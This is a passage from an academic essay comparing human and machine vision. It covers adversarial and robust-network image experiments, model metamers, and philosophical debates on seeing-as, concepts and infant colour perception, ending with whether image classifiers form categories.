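Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple cues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. One image that a network confidently called a volcano contains a glowing orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy choice if the other labels are random, but much harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". For ten images, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when the alternatives shared a visible feature with the image. Chance was 25%. The network had chosen from all 1,000 ImageNet labels and given each label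 it chose an output above 99%.

This comparison is a little unfair to people, because the program had evolved each image to suit that network. A better test used 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels were similar, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. Two networks picked at random agreed on an image more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. The researchers also made new images of static that networks labelled confidently, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

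Zhou and Firestone's results therefore show that some adversarial images contain features that people also associate with the label, but not that people and networks generally recognise the same things in these images. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they attributed this to the limits of human eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because the same program produced some images that people could match to the label and others that they couldn't. Networks also make mistakes after changes that people can easily see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

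### Small changes and human choices

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes could influence people who couldn't identify them. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network an extra first stage that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. In the experiment, 38 volunteers saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The changes were visible, at up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, but people with unlimited time still generally recognised the original animal.

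Any disturbance could make people less accurate, so the researchers also flipped each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern disturbed the picture just as much but hardly ever fooled the networks. People made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the flipped one. In another condition, volunteers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". More than half the time they chose the answer that the alteration favoured, so it had pushed them towards a particular answer.

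Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the difference in errors between the original and flipped patterns at 4 to 9 percentage points. They also saw a problem with the comparison, because large changes may hide an important part of the animal, such as the muzzle, while the flipped changes fall somewhere less important. People with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made mistakes on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls, so part of the original effect may have come from hidden details.

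Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and put no limit on viewing time. In their most convincing experiment, 389 people saw two versions of one photograph, each altered towards a different category. For example, they might see two nearly identical omelettes, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Someone who preferred the sharper picture would give the same answer to both questions, but people tended to choose the picture altered towards the category they were asked about.

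The effect was tiny. With changes of two brightness steps, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Some people probably weren't paying attention on every trial, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The question was also unusual, since neither omelette looks like a cat. People still classified the altered pictures correctly when they saw them one at a time, so the changes affected which picture they chose in a forced comparison but not the category they saw.

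These results show that people are sensitive to some of the features networks use, but give them far less weight than networks do. In a further experiment, people thought pictures altered with a vision transformer looked more like the intended category than pictures altered with a convolutional network. The transformer's changes tended to follow the edges of objects, which may be why people responded to them more.

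### Images made with robust networks

Researchers can make a network harder to fool, or "robust", by including correctly labelled adversarial images in its training. When a program uses a robust network to alter a picture, the changes often look meaningful to people. To measure how meaningful, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. They showed people the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked which animal was in each one.

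They limited the total change δ by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le 30$$

At this limit, changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers chose the new animal in advance, people named it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the chosen animal, within the same limit, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

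Gaziv and colleagues describe these as small changes that reveal unsuspected "bugs" in human vision. The changes are small compared with the difference between two typical photographs, but they are large enough to draw a recognisable muzzle or beak. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, a total of 30 alters each value by about 0.077, or 20 brightness steps, which is ten times the smallest change in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. People who report a dog may be correctly describing what the altered picture shows, so the experiment doesn't establish that they share the ordinary network's weakness. It is better evidence that a robust network's category "dog" resembles the human one, because changes that raise the network's score for "dog" also make the picture look more like a dog to people.

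The resemblance is incomplete. People needed about twice as much change as the robust networks for their answers to shift as much. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, robust networks also did worse than others on randomly distorted images, so training can make a network more human-like in one respect and less so in another.

Veerabadran and colleagues cite research in which networks also became harder to fool when they trained on more data or learned several tasks at once. These findings are from 2023 or earlier and concern image networks. The leading vision-language models of 2026 learn from far more data and write their answers, so their vulnerability could be quite different.

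### Performance and competence

Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* challenges the third assumption, that different answers reveal different abilities. It uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do with it. A native speaker of English who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They apparently drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

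Firestone thinks researchers should treat machines with the same care, and proposes three ways to do this. They can give the machine human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their artificial eye. They can give people the machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did by making participants choose from a list of labels. Or they can adapt the task to each participant, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

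One of his examples of an adapted task involves cropping. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the piece gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same pieces declined gradually, and some researchers concluded that networks recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from people. But the researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. When another group selected pieces by testing a network, the network's accuracy dropped just as sharply.

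The closed list of labels matters especially for nonsense images. As Zhou and Firestone point out, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A person can make this distinction, but a classifier can only choose the label that fits best, so "bagel" for a golden blob may mean only "more like a bagel than anything else on the list". That makes the answer somewhat less strange. It explains much less about the static that Dujmović and colleagues made, because people who only had to say which of three images best matched a given category still did no better than guessing.

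The argument about eyesight has better support, since CLIP's mistakes became more like people's when Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures. But visible changes of colour or pose can also mislead networks, and differences in eyesight can't explain those mistakes.

Firestone also uses the elephant-skinned cat as an example. He concludes that networks had been able to classify such images by shape all along, because they did so after training on repainted pictures. This stretches the distinction too far. The psychologists who tested babies with floating objects did not teach them about gravity first. Retraining shows what a network of that design can learn, not what the original network had learned but did not use.

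Firestone accepts that some differences between people and networks remain even when the test is fair. In a 2018 experiment, convolutional networks were tested on whether they could classify two simple shapes as the same or different. People learned one version of this task from about six examples, while the best network was still performing at chance after a million. The shapes were easy to see, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, so neither poor visibility nor a difference in the available answers could explain the networks' failure. Firestone compares this with the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose trainers used sign language in case only his vocal tract was preventing him from learning to speak, but who still didn't learn grammar.

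Researchers can also be unfair to machines by judging them against an inflated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". With adversarial images, researchers can easily make this mistake by assuming that people would never be fooled by anything similar. We don't know how well people would resist adversarial images designed specifically for them, because nobody can search a person's brain for the most misleading changes as a program can search a network.

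### Images that are equivalent only for the model

The altered panda image looks unchanged to people, but the network classifies it differently. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested the reverse case, images that are the same for a network but not for people. Metamers are physically different things that an observer can't tell apart. For example, a screen's mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as another image at some layer of a network.

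To make a metamer, a program starts with random noise and adjusts it until it produces the same activity at a chosen layer of the network as a photograph of, say, a cat. The later layers depend only on that activity, so they match too, and the network gives both pictures the same label. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when recognising a cat, people should see a cat in the metamer. It needn't look identical to the photograph, because people can notice many differences that don't affect the category.

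People saw the metamers and chose from 16 categories. They could usually recognise those made from early layers, which closely resembled the photographs. They did worse with those from later layers, and were close to chance with those from the last layers of standard networks. Many of these images looked like noise to people, although the networks recognised them as easily as the original photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so the labels weren't the cause. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly increases shape bias, didn't make the metamers easier for people to recognise.

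Adversarial training made networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late layers were still much harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Being hard to fool doesn't fully explain the benefit. Across all the vision models, a network's robustness correlated with how recognisable its metamers were (0.73), but mostly because robust networks as a group differed from ordinary ones. Among 25 robust networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which could have been due to chance. A network can therefore learn to ignore changes that people ignore and still ignore others that matter to people.

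Other networks also tended to have trouble with the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that each network has peculiarities that the task doesn't require. Adversarial images that fool many networks seem instead to depend on features the networks share.

The metamer test avoids some of Firestone's objections. The noise is plainly visible, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the result, and people chose from a short list of familiar categories. But the test is strict, because one unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that a network ignores something people need to recognise an object. It doesn't show how often this matters for photographs, which rarely look like these images.

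Both methods compare one network with people at a time. To compare networks with each other, researchers can use controversial stimuli, which are images synthesised so that different models give different answers. Suppose two networks label almost every ordinary photograph correctly, so that photographs can't show which one categorises more like people. A program can adjust an image until one network labels it "cat" and the other "dog", and people can then say what they see. The networks are judged by how well they predict people's answers, so nobody has to decide beforehand which answer is correct, as they would with an adversarial image. But the comparison only ranks the networks tested, and people may see neither a cat nor a dog.

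## Is all perception perception-as?

According to the perception-as thesis, whenever we perceive something, we perceive it as something. If this is true, a person at dinner sees the fork as a fork, much as someone may see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck, and the drawing is special only because it can also be seen as a rabbit. Mulhall found a version of the thesis in Wittgenstein. Several other philosophers have defended it for their own reasons and meant rather different things by it.

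In *Seeing and Seeing As* (1956), Godfrey Vesey held that if a person sees something at all, it must look like something to them, even if it only looks like "somebody doing something". What a thing looks like to someone is roughly what they would take it to be if they had no reason to think otherwise. So someone who knows that a stick standing in water is straight can still see it as bent.

N. R. Hanson, a philosopher of science, argued that what observers know shapes what they see. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) he imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believes that the sun goes round the earth, and Kepler believes that the earth moves. Both look at the same bright disc, but according to Hanson, Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson didn't think that they first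 see the same thing and then interpret it differently.

P. F. Strawson's *Imagination and Perception* (1970) starts from Kant. To see a silent, motionless dog as a dog is to see it as something that could move and bark, even if one doesn't picture it doing so. Strawson says that possible perceptions of the dog moving and barking are "alive in" the present one, and that the concept of a dog infuses the experience.

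Hans-Georg Gadamer came to the thesis through art. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he rejects the idea that people appreciate a picture by attending to pure colour and form. He calls pure seeing and pure hearing "dogmatic abstractions", because perception always includes meaning. Even a perception that matched its object perfectly would be an understanding of something as something, since the perceiver looks at some of what is there, looks away from the rest, and sees certain parts as belonging together.

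Vesey's version requires only that a thing look some way, however vaguely, while the other three involve knowledge, concepts or understanding. An argument that supports Vesey's version may therefore fail to support Strawson's.

### From looks to seeing-as

The main argument for the thesis has two premises:

1. Whatever a person sees looks some way to that person.
2. If a thing looks some way to a person, the person sees it as being that way.

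It follows that whenever people see a thing, they see it as being some way.

Unconscious perception is a problem for the first premise. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can tell apart things they insist they can't see, a condition called blindsight. Berger and Rosenthal, in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, count this as perceptual discrimination without consciousness. If blindsight is a kind of seeing, people can see things that don't look any way to them. Defenders of the argument can restrict it to conscious seeing. They can also stretch "looks" to cover whatever the visual system registers, but then the premise is no longer something we all know from our own experience.

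Fred Dretske's work seems to pose another problem. In *Seeing and Knowing* (1969) he described what he later called simple seeing. To see a thing in this sense, a person only has to distinguish it visually from its surroundings. They need not recognise it or believe anything about it. We often talk about seeing in this way. Charles Travis gives an example in *Intentionally Suffering?*: if the toad you see is the one Princess Elisabeth kissed, then you see the toad she kissed, whether or not you know about the kiss.

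People probably see a good deal that they never identify. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) describes an experiment by George Sperling in which people glimpsed 12 letters and could report only three or four. But when a signal indicated a row after the letters had disappeared, they could report three or four letters from that row, whichever row it was. They must have briefly had about ten letters available, most of which they never named.

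Such cases count against the claim that people see everything as a member of some familiar kind, but not against Vesey. A person can distinguish a toad from a lotus leaf only if the toad looks different to them, perhaps darker or lumpier, and looking darker or lumpier is already looking some way. The first premise is therefore safe for conscious seeing, as long as "some way" can include "darker than the leaf".

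It helps to separate seeing-as from two other things we report with the word "see". Take a woman looking at a stick in water:

| Report | Must there be a stick? | Must it be bent? | Must she believe it is bent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the stick | yes | no | no |
| She sees that the stick is bent | yes | yes | yes, on the usual view |
| She sees the stick as bent | yes | no | no |

Seeing-as is more like simply seeing a thing than like seeing that something is the case. It includes how the thing looks to the viewer, but it doesn't commit the viewer to a belief. Travis is less sure about seeing-as. If someone mistakes a fly close to the eye for a bird outside the window, he would rather say that the fly looked like a bird than that the person saw it as one. But he agrees that a person has to see something in order to see it as anything.

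Wittgenstein's remark about cutlery is an objection to the conclusion that all perception is perception-as. He wrote that it would make no sense to say, at the sight of a knife and fork, "Now I am seeing ..." The usual reply draws on Paul Grice, who pointed out that a sentence can be true and still be a strange thing to say. If I look at a red postbox in good light and say "It looks red to me", you will wonder what I doubt, even though what I said is true.

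Suppose a guest who has never seen cutlery takes the fork for a small rake. The host can now say, "I see it as a fork and you see it as a rake." This seems true, and the guest's arrival hasn't changed how the fork looks to the host, so the host seems to have seen it as a fork all along. A follower of Wittgenstein could answer that the host is only saying what he knows the object to be, as Baz says of the woman who answers "a rabbit". Grice's reply therefore removes a reason to reject the thesis, but establishing it still requires the two premises.

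### Does vision take a stand?

Travis (2012), *Siegel's Contents*, attacks the second premise. Its main target is the philosopher Susanna Siegel, who argues that visual experiences represent things as being a certain way and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. Travis denies that perception represents things as being any way at all.

In Travis's example, John walks past Pia. She sees him walking, and he looks the way a walking man looks. To see *that* he is walking, she has to bring the scene under a general description, which would have fitted just as well if he had worn different shoes. If John went by in a blur, she may have seen him walking without seeing that he was. Travis takes this distinction from Gottlob Frege, who held that we see the sun but recognise in thought that it has set. Travis concludes that things look a certain way but don't thereby look *to be* that way, and writes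 that vision "takes no stands" on how things are.

One of Siegel's examples is a fish in a bowl that looks as if it is to the right of a toy castle but is actually directly above it. Siegel regards this experience as inaccurate. Travis answers that a fish above a castle looks exactly like that from where the viewer is standing. More than one arrangement could produce the same appearance, and nothing in the appearance makes one of them the arrangement that the experience represents. Travis holds that if the viewer makes a mistake, it is in what the viewer concludes.

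This works well for the fishbowl, where the water and glass explain the odd look, but less well when the cause is in the viewer. People who have stared at a waterfall for a while see the rocks beside it drift upwards, though the rocks aren't moving and the light from them hasn't changed. Travis could say that it is for the viewers just as though the rocks were moving, and that only thought could take them to be moving. But the viewers don't think the rocks are moving, and the rocks still seem to drift. This is hard to describe without saying that the viewers see the rocks as moving upwards. If the same visual process is at work when they watch a kite, it seems natural to say that they see the kite as rising too.

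Travis has an answer to that last step. Even if some illusions involve representing things as being a certain way, he sees no reason to assume that ordinary perception does, since in ordinary perception the thing itself is there to be seen. His position is consistent, but it gives up the simplest explanation of why the drifting rocks and the rising kite look alike, so the second premise seems more likely true than false. If it is true, the argument supports Vesey's modest thesis, limited to conscious seeing.

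### Which concept would it be?

Most philosophers in this debate take a concept to be a part of the thoughts people use in reasoning. Someone with the concept of a dog can think that dogs bark, that the neighbour has two dogs and that this animal isn't one. Conceptualists hold that at least some perceptions contain concepts in this sense. One of their arguments is that perceptions give us reasons for our beliefs, and that a perception can do this only if we have the concepts needed to grasp what it represents.

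In *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, Gauker (2017) challenges conceptualists to say which concepts a given perception contains. Someone looking at a brown wooden Windsor armchair might be seeing it as a chair, as a Windsor chair, as a wooden armchair or as a piece of wooden furniture. Gauker can't see how to choose between these, even for his own perceptions, and knows of no experiment that would settle the question.

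Gauker also rejects a possible conceptualist reply, that perceptions contain only the most specific concepts, such as that of one exact shape or shade. If someone cuts a blue slab in two and moves one half forward, shaving a little off the sides, the two pieces can look just like the whole slab from a certain angle, so the perception can't be of one exact shape. Two different browns can also look identical when one has a red background and the other a blue one, and nothing makes one of them, rather than the other, the shade that the viewer's experience represents.

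The slab is close to Travis's fishbowl, but Gauker, unlike Travis, concludes that perceptions do represent things, in the way a thermometer reading represents temperature. The reading can be wrong, but it doesn't classify the room as belonging to a kind. He models a perception as a mark in a space with many dimensions, for colour, size, aspects of shape and even jerkiness of movement (squirrels are jerkier than cats). The closer two marks are, the more alike the things perceived seem. Each mark corresponds to the real qualities its cause would have had if the perceiver's senses had worked normally for the species. The perception is accurate to the extent that the thing's actual qualities are close to these.

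On this account, seeing the duck-rabbit as a duck means placing its mark nearer to the marks left by ducks than to those left by rabbits. The drawing is so sketchy that the viewer has some choice. The viewer must have seen ducks, but doesn't need to think of them as ducks.

Gauker supports this with a small experiment on his readers. He shows them drawings of two odd objects, a box with a tapering hole through it and a rectangular base with a tube sticking out. Readers presumably have no ready-made concept for either kind of object, since if they had one for the second, they should know whether it also covers an object with a square tube, or one whose tube comes out at the back as well. He then shows them an ambiguous drawing, and they can still see it as either object.

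A conceptualist could say that readers rely only on more general concepts, such as "hole" and "sticking out". Gauker thinks that people put such descriptions together afterwards, to talk about the objects. The experiment doesn't rule out the conceptualist's explanation, but it casts doubt on whether seeing a thing as a such-and-such always requires a concept of such-and-suches. The idea of choice is a weaker point in Gauker's account, because aspects often change when the viewer isn't trying to change them, and the similarity space doesn't explain why.

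Gauker describes three kinds of seeing-as, and ambiguous figures are only one of them. In the second, experience makes perception more precise. People who have studied many tree leaves have many marks to measure a new leaf against, so they can place it more exactly. People might learn to tell Jackson Pollock's drip paintings from forgeries in this way without being able to state the difference. In the third, a very familiar thing, such as the family dog, may add a dimension to a person's perceptual space, so that two other animals seem more alike because both resemble the dog. Since experience has shaped every adult's space in such ways, Gauker concludes that all adult seeing is seeing-as. He doesn't extend this to babies, whose first perceptions probably aren't seeing-as.

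Orlandi's *The Innocent Eye: Seeing-As Without Concepts* (2011) also separates seeing-as from concepts, arguing that a person can see the duck-rabbit as a duck without applying the concept of a duck to it. In a later paper, Orlandi explains why we switch between ways of seeing such figures, without supposing that the visual system interprets them.

### Block's marks of perception

If some seeing-as involves concepts and some doesn't, we need a way to tell whether a given case is perception or a judgement that follows it. Ned Block proposes several marks of perception.

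The drifting rocks are an example of adaptation. When people look at something for a while, they become less sensitive to it, and what they see next shifts in the opposite direction. The effect is often confined to the part of the retina that was exposed. Judgements are different. People may take the same grey wisp for steam over a pot and for smoke over a chimney, but their judgement never depends on where on the retina it falls.

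Rivalry occurs when someone sees a face with one eye and a house with the other. Any mixture is brief, and the person's perception alternates between the face and the house for as long as the pictures remain. Fruit flies show something similar, though they presumably think very little. Another example is the Necker cube, which reverses even as an afterimage. Adaptation to a cube of one size doesn't carry over to a cube of another size. People can, however, consider two sides of a philosophical question without being forced to alternate between them.

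A single red dot pops out among dots of a very different colour, and adding more of the other dots hardly slows the search for it. This happens even in four-month-old infants. The last mark is illusory contours, which are edges people see where there are none, such as the sides of a white triangle that seems to lie across three black discs.

Block treats these marks as symptoms of perception that usually occur together, not as its definition. A robot might perceive even if it did so slowly and never adapted. He relies on the marks' agreement because the case for each depends partly on the others.

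Adaptation effects can separate hearing from judging where introspection is little help. Arthur Samuel played people words such as "academic" with the "d" replaced by noise, and they reported hearing the "d" along with the noise. After many such words, they were less likely to classify an ambiguous sound as "d". Real "d" sounds have the same effect, though a stronger one, so people seem to have heard the missing sound rather than just inferred it. Samuel found no adaptation to whole spoken words, although his listeners knew which sounds were words. By Block's test, then, people perceive a sound as a "d", but may recognise a word as "academic" only in thought.

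Block therefore distinguishes two kinds of seeing-as. Someone who looks at a plate can perceptually see it as circular without using any concept, and can also judge that it is circular, which takes a concept. The two usually occur together, so it is easy to attribute features of the judgement to the perception. Recognition isn't always perceptual seeing-as. Block says he can visually recognise a pipe wrench without seeing it as one.

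### Infants and colours

Most arguments for perception without concepts concern fine detail. People can tell hundreds of shades apart, but have concepts for perhaps a few dozen colours. A conceptualist can grant this and still insist that seeing a thing as belonging to a category, such as red, requires a concept. Block uses the case of infants to argue against even this weaker position.

It begins with evidence that infants perceive colour categories. The wavelengths in a rainbow change smoothly, but people see bands, because two shades look more different if they lie on opposite sides of a category boundary. Four-month-old infants seem to have such boundaries. They move their eyes to a coloured patch faster when it belongs to a different category from the background than when it is an equally different shade of the same category. Once they are bored with one colour, a colour from a new category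 revives their interest, but a new shade from the old category mostly doesn't. Anna Franklin and her colleagues used this loss and recovery of interest to find five categories in infants of four to six months, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

The second half of the argument is that these infants don't normally use colour in thinking. Teresa Wilcox showed infants an object that passed behind a screen too narrow to hide two things. When a box went in and a ball came out, infants of four and a half months looked longer than usual, as if surprised. At seven and a half months, they looked longer when one kind of object replaced another, such as a truck replacing a duck. But when a red ball went in and a green ball came out, they didn't look longer until they were eleven and a half months old. Block concludes that for about half a year infants perceive colour categories but don't use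 concepts of colour. If so, they see the ball as red without a concept of red.

E. J. Green disputes both halves, in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*. Being sensitive to a boundary, Green argues, isn't the same as representing the categories on either side of it. The visual system might simply be biased towards certain central shades, which would act like magnets. Suppose that shades run from 0 to 100, with a central green at 20, a central blue at 80 and the boundary at 50, and that each shade looks one fifth closer to its nearest centre than it is:

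| Actual shade | Side of the boundary | Perceived shade |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | green | 32.8 |
| 46 | green | 40.8 |
| 56 | blue | 60.8 |

The shades in each pair are actually 10 apart, but the two greens look only 8 apart, while the neighbouring green and blue look 20 apart. A green patch would therefore stand out much better against the blue than against the other green. This system contains only particular shades, slightly displaced, and nothing that stands for "green" in general. There is evidence of such a bias in adults, who choose a shade too close to the central one when they match a coloured square to a colour wheel, even with both in view. The researchers who found this couldn't tell whether their participants also represented the categories themselves.

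Against the second half, Green cites experiments in which younger infants did react to colour. Zsuzsa Kaldy and Erik Blaser first found a change of colour and a change of shape that attracted the attention of nine-month-olds equally. They then hid an object behind a screen and revealed one that differed in colour or in shape. Infants looked longer in both cases, and they stayed surprised by the colour changes for more trials. Wilcox herself found that infants of seven and a half months noticed the colour of a ball if they had first seen, for example, a red cup pour salt and a green cup pound a peg. Green suggests that infants often notice colours but don't think a change of colour matters much, perhaps because things appear to change colour whenever they move into shadow.

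Block replies that training may have given the infants in the cup experiment a new ability. That is possible, but Kaldy and Blaser's infants had no such training. Their results make it hard to maintain that infants under eleven months don't normally take in colours, but don't establish that the infants had *concepts* of colour, because an expectation about what will come out from behind a screen may not require concepts. Green acknowledges this, and claims only that Block hasn't refuted conceptualism.

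The magnet explanation also doesn't undermine Vesey's thesis. Even if infants don't represent red as such, they may still see the ball as having a particular shade, and so see it as being some way. They would lack the kind of seeing-as in which different shades share a category.

Categories are a further difficulty for Block because he also believes that perception is iconic, or roughly picture-like. He means that differences between perceptions mirror differences between things by degrees, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer mirrors the temperature. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, points out that categories don't seem to come in degrees, since one thing isn't "facier" than another. Perceived colours might still be graded in a space that is stretched near the category boundaries, and Green proposes something similar. But then better discrimination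 near the boundaries would no longer be evidence that perception sorts colours into categories. Block hasn't yet explained how the categories he needs for his argument about infants fit with the degrees he needs for his account of perception.

### Adding concepts to qualities

Berger and Rosenthal hold that only some perception requires concepts. In their view, people perceive colours, shapes and sounds through mental qualities, without needing concepts. Mental qualities are the properties of a perceptual state that allow someone to tell one stimulus from another. Each shade a person can discriminate, for example, is represented by its own mental quality. To see a dog as a dog, a person needs suitable mental qualities and also the concept of a dog, the same one that occurs in thoughts about dogs.

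They argue that mental qualities couldn't do this alone. A shop-window model of a dog may have the same colours and shape as a real dog, but only seeing the thing as a dog entitles someone to think there is a mammal in the room. Dogs also look so different from one another, and from different sides, that no single cluster of qualities would cover them all.

Berger and Rosenthal can accept most of what Block says about infants, because telling colours apart needs only mental qualities. They add that infants may fail to follow a colour behind a screen for lack of attention, even if they have some simple concept of it. They can also account for fine shades, because people without a name for a shade can still think of it as a little brighter than another or closer to orange than a third.

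On their account, Strawson is right about the dog but wrong if he means all perception. People usually conceptualise even a plain red patch, but someone half asleep may see the red through a mental quality alone, without seeing it as a red patch or a red object. Whether this counts as perception-as depends on whether representing a colour is enough.

The obvious objection is that the concept belongs to a belief that follows the perception. Berger and Rosenthal answer that the mental qualities determine the concept much more tightly than they would determine an independent belief. They also appeal to the fact that we say we see dogs as dogs and hear trains as trains. But we also say we see that the sun has set, and Frege had good reason to think this reports a thought. Block's marks would be a better test. If staring at dogs made an ambiguous animal look less like a dog, and only at the same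 place on the retina, that would be good evidence that people see dogs as dogs in perception itself. Psychologists would still have to find out whether the visual system uses the same representation of dogs that people use when they reason about them, as Berger and Rosenthal's view requires, or a different one, as Block's does.

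## Is giving an image a label the same as seeing it as something?

If perceiving a thing always means perceiving it as something, there is a quick argument that image classifiers perceive as people do. A classifier given a picture always returns a category, such as "cat", so it takes every picture as something, just as a perceiver does.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because even if all perceivers categorise, it doesn't follow that everything that categorises perceives. A defender could add that perceiving a thing as a cat is nothing more than sorting it under "cat". The argument would still fail, because the label doesn't show that sorting took place.

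Suppose an engineer builds a classifier with 1,000 labels and never trains it. Its weights are random, so every output is close to 0.001, but one is slightly higher than the others, and the program reports "teapot" for a photograph of a cat. It would also label a photograph taken with the lens cap on. The softmax and the rule "report the highest output" guarantee a label whatever the earlier layers compute. A program that ignored the picture and always printed "teapot" would also give every image a label. Classifiers that score each label separately can return no label, and it would be odd if this more careful design made them worse candidates for perceiving.

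Forced answers are also poor evidence of what people see. The volunteers who had to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat chose one, but they still saw both as omelettes. Conversely, a person can see a shape in the fog as dark and to the left of a tree without having a name for it.

A trained classifier is a better candidate for applying categories than a random one because its label depends on the picture in roughly the right way. The label usually changes when a dog replaces a cat in the picture, but usually stays the same when the cat moves a little to the left. To decide whether this amounts to applying a category, we have to look at how the classifier gets from the pixels to the label.

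### How a network could form a category

In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner connects this to an old problem about general ideas. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked him, since nobody can picture such a triangle. Berkeley and David Hume thought that people reason about triangles by letting particular ones stand in for the rest. But they couldn't explain how the mind finds suitable examples, and Hume attributed this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

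Everyday categories are harder still, because a cat seen from the front can have more in common, pixel by pixel, with a dog seen from the front than with the same cat seen from behind. Engineers call differences of position, size and angle nuisance variation, because these differences change the pixels without changing the category. To sort cats from dogs, a network has to group pictures by something other than how closely their pixels match.

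Convolutional networks do this partly by pooling, which replaces several neighbouring values with a single one, often the largest. The table shows six neighbouring outputs of a filter that responds to vertical edges, and the result of keeping only the largest value in each half:

| | Filter outputs | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| edge in second place | 0 9 0 0 0 0 | 9 0 |
| edge in third place | 0 0 9 0 0 0 | 9 0 |
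| no edge | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 |

One way to compare two rows is to square the differences between their values and add up the squares. Before pooling, the first row differs from the second by 162 and from the third by only 81, so an edge counts as more like no edge than like the same edge one step along. After pooling, the first row differs from the second by 0 and from the third by 81. Moving the edge to the fourth place would still change the result, so one round of pooling tolerates only small shifts. Networks repeat the process over many layers with more complex features.

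Buckner borrows a metaphor from neuroscientists, in which the pictures of each category form a sheet of paper in the space of possible features. At first the sheets for cats and dogs are crumpled into one ball. Each layer of the network unfolds them a little, until a straight cut can separate them. This layered design goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1962 described cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one position, and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area.

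On this account, Locke's general idea of a triangle is a whole region of the unfolded space rather than a picture, so it can cover triangles of every shape without having inconsistent angles itself. If a system could also run the transformations backwards, it could produce the particular triangles that Berkeley and Hume needed. Imagen and other generators produce images of particular dogs from the word "dog", though by a different method from the one Buckner has in mind.

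Buckner credits networks only with "conceptualizations", a term he takes from Gauker for an individual's own way of representing a category. He doesn't credit them with concepts in Frege's sense, which different people can share and which have objective standards of correct use. He explains the networks' success largely by features of the convolutional design, including pooling. But standard vision transformers have no pooling between their layers and classify at least as well, so pooling is at most one way to make a network tolerant of variation within a category.

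### Finding concepts inside a network

If networks form categories, researchers should be able to find them. One method, network dissection, led to the claim that a network trained on scenes had a unit for aeroplanes. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, explains how it works. The researchers took images in which people had marked every object, and found the regions where a unit was exceptionally active. If A is the active region and B the region marked "aeroplane", the match between them is

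$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If the unit is active over 100 pixels, the aeroplane covers 80 and they share 60, the match is 60/120, or 0.5.

A match of this kind doesn't show that the network uses the unit. In a later study of an image generator, the same group switched off units that matched trees. The more they switched off, the fewer trees appeared in the generator's pictures. This is much better evidence that a network uses such units, although it comes from a generator rather than a classifier.

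Räz also worries that network dissection picks the best match for a unit from a fixed list of named things, so the match will be wrong if what the unit responds to isn't on the list. Another method, called TCAV, lets researchers supply their own examples. They might collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, find the direction in a layer's activity that best separates the two sets, and test how closely this direction is associated with "zebra". But a set of examples never fixes one meaning, because the striped pictures may also have strong contrast or tend to show animals. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, and testing them on artificial pictures in which the experimenters control what varies.

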